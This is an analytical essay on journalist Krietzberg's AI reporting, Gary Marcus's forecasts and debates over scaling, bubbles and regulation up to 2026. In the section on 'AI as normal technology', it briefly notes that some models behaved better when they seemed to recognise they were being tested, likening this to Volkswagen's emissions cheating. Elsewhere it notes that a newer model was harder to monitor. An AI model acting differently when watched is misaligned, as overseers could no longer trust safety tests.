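Marcus also predicted that OpenAI might become a surveillance company that knows everything about its users and sells that information. He was particularly worried about political advertising. OpenAI now has an advertising business, which a spokesman described to the *Wall Street Journal* as "scaling rapidly". That is a step toward what Marcus feared, but it doesn't show that the company manipulates voters.

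### Krietzberg's questions

For most of the hour, Krietzberg supplied a premise and Marcus extended it. Krietzberg introduced the bubble by saying that investors had "started to realize that there are diminishing returns", which was the point in dispute. He also called Musk "a hype man for everything". Five of the seven links under the episode lead to Marcus's book, testimony or blog. Google Cloud sponsored the episode, but Marcus still said that Google had become less ethical.

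The format suits a listener who wants to know what Marcus thinks, but it is less useful for judging whether he is right, because Krietzberg never asks what result would change Marcus's mind. It would have been a good time to get his answer on the record, since o1's release was only days away.

Krietzberg associated extinction risk with "pseudoscience", but Marcus replied that p(doom), the probability that machines kill us all, is "a real thing in a way". He put his own estimate very low because annihilating the species would take a lot of work. He had told AFP much the same in 2023, calling extinction scenarios "not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He worried more about lesser disasters, such as an accidental escalation of war.

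Surviving two more years doesn't show whether a low estimate of the probability of extinction was right. Marcus also suspected company executives of using warnings of doom as hype, as Freethink had in 2023. Yet Tangermann notes that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market flotation warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect the company, but a prospectus is still an odd place to use a risk as hype.

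Krietzberg pressed Marcus on whether slowing down had any value, pointing out that many people who want a pause are worried about current harms. Marcus said he knew of no research so dangerous that he would forbid it, but he could see a good argument for making companies produce a safety case before deployment, meaning evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. He again compared this to drug approval, in which regulators tell a company to come back with a plan for the side effects. If a hiring tool discriminates, he said, the public could wait six months or two years while its developer fixes it.

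However, Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023) reports that Marcus had signed the March 2023 open letter, which called for a halt to training. By his own distinction, training is research. He may have changed his mind, or signed because he shared the letter's general worry, but Krietzberg didn't ask. The distinction is also less safe to rely on for AI agents than for drugs, because an agent with internet access can do damage during the test, while an untested drug stays in the laboratory until somebody carries it out.

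Krietzberg's best question was whether reliable AI would be a good thing. People who know that chatbots make things up have a reason not to trust them, he said, and a better system would remove that protection. Marcus disagreed. He loved the idea of an AI tutor for children whose parents can't afford a tutor, and of an AI home doctor for people who can't get to a real one. He saw "no moral reason" against them if they worked.

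But the two had just discussed a study of about a thousand Turkish students in which a chatbot helped with practice problems and the benefit was gone by the exam. Marcus guessed that the students had memorized solutions and overestimated their understanding. A chatbot that never made a mistake could have the same effect, or a worse one. Marcus seems to have moved closer to Krietzberg's view since then. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) lists "cognitive surrender" among the technology's harms, along with deepfake pornography and phishing. Marcus also concedes there that the effects on jobs have been more modest than some people expected.

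### What Marcus said in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Marcus was impressed. The model scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, and 99% with extra software around it. The test's organizers found that Astra recorded what it learned in a compact symbolic notation and used those notes to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of arguing for symbolic models of the world.

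Marcus has a point, since he had said LLMs lacked explicit symbols. But his opponents could fairly answer that a neural network learned to write the symbols itself, without needing a separate reasoning program. OpenAI hadn't explained enough about the system to settle the matter, and Marcus complained about that.

Marcus did not accept OpenAI president Greg Brockman's claim that Astra was AGI. He expected it to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later fits the first prediction. For the second, he pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. He was also uneasy that Astra was more capable than earlier models and harder to monitor.

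In November, Marcus (2026) returned to the bubble in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected", but argued that the end was near. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had fallen 29% in six months, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. Three days later he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. He had been right about Oracle, whose shares had fallen about 61% since September 2025, when he described the excitement over its deal with OpenAI as "peak bubble".

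The cause only partly matched what Marcus had told Krietzberg. In 2024 he expected AI companies to run out of money and stop ordering chips, which would bring down Nvidia, although he wasn't sure who would fall first. In 2026 the shock came from Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal. Nvidia had been financing many of its customers, and Marcus thought the interim chief would end that financing.

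He also thought Anthropic would have trouble selling its shares that week. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above their offer price even though US indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. That made Anthropic worth $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan (2026) in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, well short of the $2 trillion it had hoped for. A week later, Mowshowitz reported that Trump had stepped in to reinstate Huang, which removed one of Marcus's main reasons for thinking Nvidia's money would run out.

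## Sources at The Deep View and Puck, November 2024 to 2026

At The Deep View, Krietzberg wrote a newsletter every weekday. Its archive lists ten issues under his name for the ten weekdays from 30 October to 12 November 2024. Two cover tech companies' earnings, and three mention an interview in the title. He still quoted academics, but he needed far more sources than he had at TheStreet, and many of them worked at AI companies.

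### Diminishing returns at OpenAI

In *OpenAI, others dealing with ‘diminishing returns’ in current architecture*, on 12 November, Krietzberg took up the argument that Marcus had made on his podcast. AI companies relied on "scaling laws", the observed pattern that models improve as developers add training data and computing power. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers said Orion wasn't reliably better than GPT-4.

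Marcus said that scaling laws "are not physical laws", only generalizations that held while there was enough fresh data and computing power. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said that no known regularity guarantees that models will gain new abilities as they grow. Krietzberg also quoted Yam Peleg, an AI researcher who had heard about a "HUGE wall" at an unnamed laboratory. Krietzberg clearly presents only one remark as first-hand, Marcus's view that the field probably needs a new paradigm.

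Jill Nephew, who founded the software company Inqwire, based her argument on Zipf's law. Under this law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word should appear 5,000 times as often as the 10,000th. Nephew argued that reasoning involves millions of rarely used words, and that no dataset could ever contain enough examples of them.

Zipf's law itself suggests less cause for alarm. In a vocabulary of a million words, the rarest would appear about once in every 14 million words of text, or some 70,000 times in a trillion words, and developers were already training on more text than that. Rare combinations of ideas are a harder problem because there are vastly more of them than any dataset can hold, but the law for single words doesn't measure those.

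The reporting on Orion was sound. Three months later, in *Paris AI Summit*, Krietzberg wrote that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5 and that it would be the company's last model without built-in step-by-step reasoning. His conclusion in November, that "scale is not the solution" and LLMs remain "fundamentally flawed", went further than the evidence. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* pointed out that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is only one part of development. The think tank was right that it was premature to doubt rapid progress. Krietzberg mentioned only briefly that OpenAI was looking for ways to improve models after training, and he left out o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

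### Sources with something to sell

In *A new approach to AI evaluation* on 18 December, Krietzberg interviewed Douwe Kiela, chief executive of Contextual AI, which sells AI systems to businesses. Kiela said that anybody could now use a language model but few people knew how to test one. His company had released a product for testing them the day before.

The product, LMUnit, is a model that marks each response as a pass or a fail on a test the developer writes in ordinary language, such as whether an answer follows a required format. Contextual said existing methods, such as paying people to grade answers or asking another language model to judge them, were too expensive, too technical or too coarse.

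Kiela knew the subject well, having co-written the original paper on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. But the story includes no test results and no outside researcher, so readers cannot tell whether LMUnit judges answers better than its competitors. Kiela's more general advice, which a customer could use without buying anything from him, was to test the whole system, since the language model is often only about 20% of it.

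The same issue promoted a podcast episode in which Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, discussed the limits of self-driving cars. By then academics were becoming a minority on the podcast. Of the thirteen guests from episode 8 to episode 20, ten worked for companies and three for universities: Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara; Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside; and Nada Sanders, a supply-chain specialist at Northeastern.

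The Deep View's podcast site credits Krietzberg with 27 episodes, but he probably hosted fewer. In the podcast's feed, the episode notes stop naming him as host after episode 20, on 29 April 2025. The notes for the last seven, released between 20 May and 6 October, refer to "we" or the "Deep View Team", so 20 is a safer count.

Some of the company guests discussed subjects other than bigger models. Dor Skuler, the founder of Intuition Robotics, discussed digital companionship. Chris Bishop, the director of Microsoft Research's AI for Science, discussed Aurora, a model of the atmosphere, and MatterGen, which generates new materials. Krietzberg's outline for the Bishop episode includes a comparison of weather models with ChatGPT, similar to a distinction Luccioni had drawn for him in 2023. It also includes a question about whether AGI is worth pursuing for science.

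Some guests were openly skeptical of AGI. The episode with David Cox, IBM's vice president for AI models, is titled "Tools, not gods" and has a segment named "AGI is a distraction". The episode with Igor Jablokov, founder of the AI company Pryon, has a segment on why the biggest cloud companies won't reach AGI. Both men's companies sell AI tools to businesses and benefit if customers stop waiting for AGI, so their agreement with Marcus is weaker support for his view than it might seem.

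The phrase "smoke and mirrors", in the headline about the Paris AI summit of February 2025, also came from a company source, Seena Rejal, an executive at the startup NetMind. Rejal told Krietzberg that companies were using the "holy grail of AGI" to attract investment and avoid regulation. Sixty countries had signed a statement that promoted innovation and did not mention AI's risks, but the United States and Britain had refused to sign it.

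Rejal's theory doesn't explain much of what happened in Paris. Governments were themselves eager to race, and President Emmanuel Macron announced more than $110 billion in private investment for France. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AGI soon and had investors to please, yet he called the summit a missed opportunity to address the risks. That would be an odd complaint from someone using AGI to keep regulators away. Yoshua Bengio, an academic computer scientist, made the same complaint. Krietzberg covered both men in one sentence, noting that they had predicted AGI "despite a lack of clear evidence".

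He gave more space to Andriy Burkov, an AI expert who called the event as ridiculous as a summit on teleportation. Krietzberg then explained that he doubted AGI and extinction risk because there was no agreed definition of AGI, resources were limited, and human thought was far more flexible than an LLM's mimicry. The lack of a definition is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a date, but it has little bearing on danger, since a system can be dangerous whether or not it counts as AGI. Despite his doubts, Krietzberg wrote that any company trying to build such a system should have oversight, though he thought governing current harms was far more important.

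### AI as a normal technology

Krietzberg returned to Narayanan's work on 21 April 2025 in *A description, prediction and prescription*, which explained a paper by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that people will take decades to adopt it fully and can stay in control of it while they do. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant.

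Their prediction separates progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the even slower work of reorganizing businesses around them. Methods can improve suddenly, but the authors think sudden economic effects are implausible. They point out that in areas like insurance and criminal justice, people still predict risk with decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is safety, because a more complex model is harder to test for every situation it might meet.

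The adoption figures seem to contradict them. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Krietzberg answered that Apple's first computer cost the equivalent of $3,700 today, while ChatGPT is free. He did not mention that trying a chatbot is also a much smaller step than rebuilding a company's work around one.

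Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if AI is normal, discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophe. They reject the old thought experiment in which a robot, told to make as many paperclips as possible, destroys humanity to do so. They say engineers would test such a robot before using it, and would shut it down and redesign it if it misbehaved, as they do with cars.

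That answer depends on tests showing how a system will behave in use, but some models have already behaved better when they seemed to recognize that they were being tested. Cars have had this problem too. Volkswagen programmed its diesels to detect emissions tests, and regulators took about six years to expose it. Volkswagen intended the deception, but an AI developer might not know that its model behaves differently in tests.

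The economic prediction has held up better, as Marcus's 2026 concession about jobs suggests, and AI's sudden advances in mathematics fit the authors' view that methods can improve rapidly. OpenAI's revenue is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. By November 2026 it was running at about thirteen times its 2024 level, although that is still a tiny share of the world economy.

Krietzberg called the framing "much-needed" and quoted no one who disagreed with it. He did point out the paper's important qualification that its view holds "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". He then wrote that nearly every evidence-based concern about AI has almost nothing to do with the technology itself, only with the people using it. This is hard to reconcile with his regular complaints about hallucination, which is a fault in the technology.

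Krietzberg had chosen an important paper, "AI as Normal Technology." Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after it and describe it there as the most influential thing either had done. A year later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) was still asking whether AI is normal.

### Newton, Marcus and the AI skeptics

Journalists were meanwhile arguing about how seriously to take sources like Marcus. In December 2024, Casey Newton, who co-hosts the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork, divided AI's critics into two camps in his newsletter, Platformer. He wrote in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that outside critics tend to think AI "is fake and sucks", while people who build or study it tend to think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second group and made Marcus the main representative of the first.

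Newton pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that tech companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Neither figure proves much, since people use unreliable products and companies spend heavily in bubbles. His argument about progress was stronger. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Newton accused the skeptics of "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while its developers raised the ceiling.

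Marcus told Krietzberg that developers often train models on the exact examples critics publish, so a model can pass those and still fail on slight variations. Researchers can check this by using new problems. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been published before AI proved it in 2026, so memorization cannot explain that result. Marcus could still say that a system able to prove a famous theorem may fail at easier tasks.

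In his reply, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus objected that a stupid AI can also be dangerous, because a model that is blind to facts can produce propaganda and an army could choose targets with one that hallucinates. He also wrote that AGI would come eventually, and that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns was reason to prepare immediately. Newton had admitted in his essay that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake, but still blamed him for helping people who do.

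Newton and Marcus were both partly right. Newton saw more clearly where the technology was going, and Marcus showed that the two camps described the critics poorly. Willison (2024) noted that Benjamin Riley, an educator, counted at least nine groups of skeptics. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real and the hype is manufactured, a position outside both camps.

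In the dispute, Marcus listed skeptics whom Newton had ignored, including Luccioni and Cummings, both of whom Krietzberg interviewed. Neither Marcus nor Newton mentioned Krietzberg. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus suggested that journalists "try too hard to be close to industry" and complained that skeptics had to challenge executives' claims because reporters like Newton would not.

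Krietzberg did challenge them. He also came close to the position Newton was attacking when he argued, in his newsletter issue on Orion, that LLMs only imitate reasoning, that returns were diminishing and that more scale would not help. But he wanted oversight of the companies pursuing AGI, so he fit Newton's camps about as poorly as Marcus did.

### Puck

Puck advertises The Hidden Layer as the industry's source for reporting on the "trillion-dollar business" of AI, and Krietzberg's sources there include more people with power over that business. For "Amazon's A.G.I. Prime" he spent 45 minutes with Danielle Perszyk. Like Marcus, she is a cognitive scientist, but she works at Amazon's AGI laboratory. According to Krietzberg, she feels anxious whenever she opens her computer to a pile of alerts and messages, which is one reason she is interested in AI. Marcus complained that LLMs lack something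 human minds have, while Perszyk, at least in this part of the story, is interested in how software affects human attention.

In July 2025 Krietzberg wrote about the failure of a plan to stop American states from regulating AI for five to ten years. Ninety-nine senators had voted to remove it from Donald Trump's budget bill. He quoted Adam Thierer, the think-tank analyst who first proposed such a moratorium, calling the reversal a "major turning point" in technology policy. Thierer is a useful source because he could explain a policy that most of Krietzberg's earlier experts would have opposed. The story's title, "The A.I. Moratorium War Is Just Beginning…", proved accurate that December, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

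Krietzberg returned to AI's energy use with "A.I. Goes Nuclear!" in November 2025. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were betting on nuclear power for their data centers. Nuclear safety experts, who could draw on decades of data about reactor accidents, warned that weaker regulation could create risks. Krietzberg wrote that the White House's deregulatory language often mirrored the companies' own.

For "Id, Ego & A.I.," Krietzberg tried an AI therapist called Ash. When he told it that a close friend had moved to Boston, it asked whether they had kept in touch by phone. He texted the friend the next day. He wrote that he had already planned to, but that the suggestion still had some effect on him. One user's experience is little evidence of whether AI therapy works, but it does show why people might like it.

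In a March 2026 interview relayed by Roush, Krietzberg described how he separates innovation from marketing. "I have to sit where the science is," he said. He asks whether there is evidence for a claim, and "the conversation can start and stop there". This test works well for a company's claims about a product it already sells, but it is harder to apply to forecasts like Gladstone's. Skeptical claims have to pass it too, and Peleg's secondhand account of a wall at an unnamed laboratory would have failed.

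Krietzberg also said that he doesn't use AI to draft stories, summarize documents or filter his email. He thinks struggling through early drafts is necessary to understand a subject, and he has "paranoid trust issues" with any tool that takes him away from a primary source. The daily deadline at The Deep View could also keep him from primary sources, as when he relied on The Information for the Orion story.
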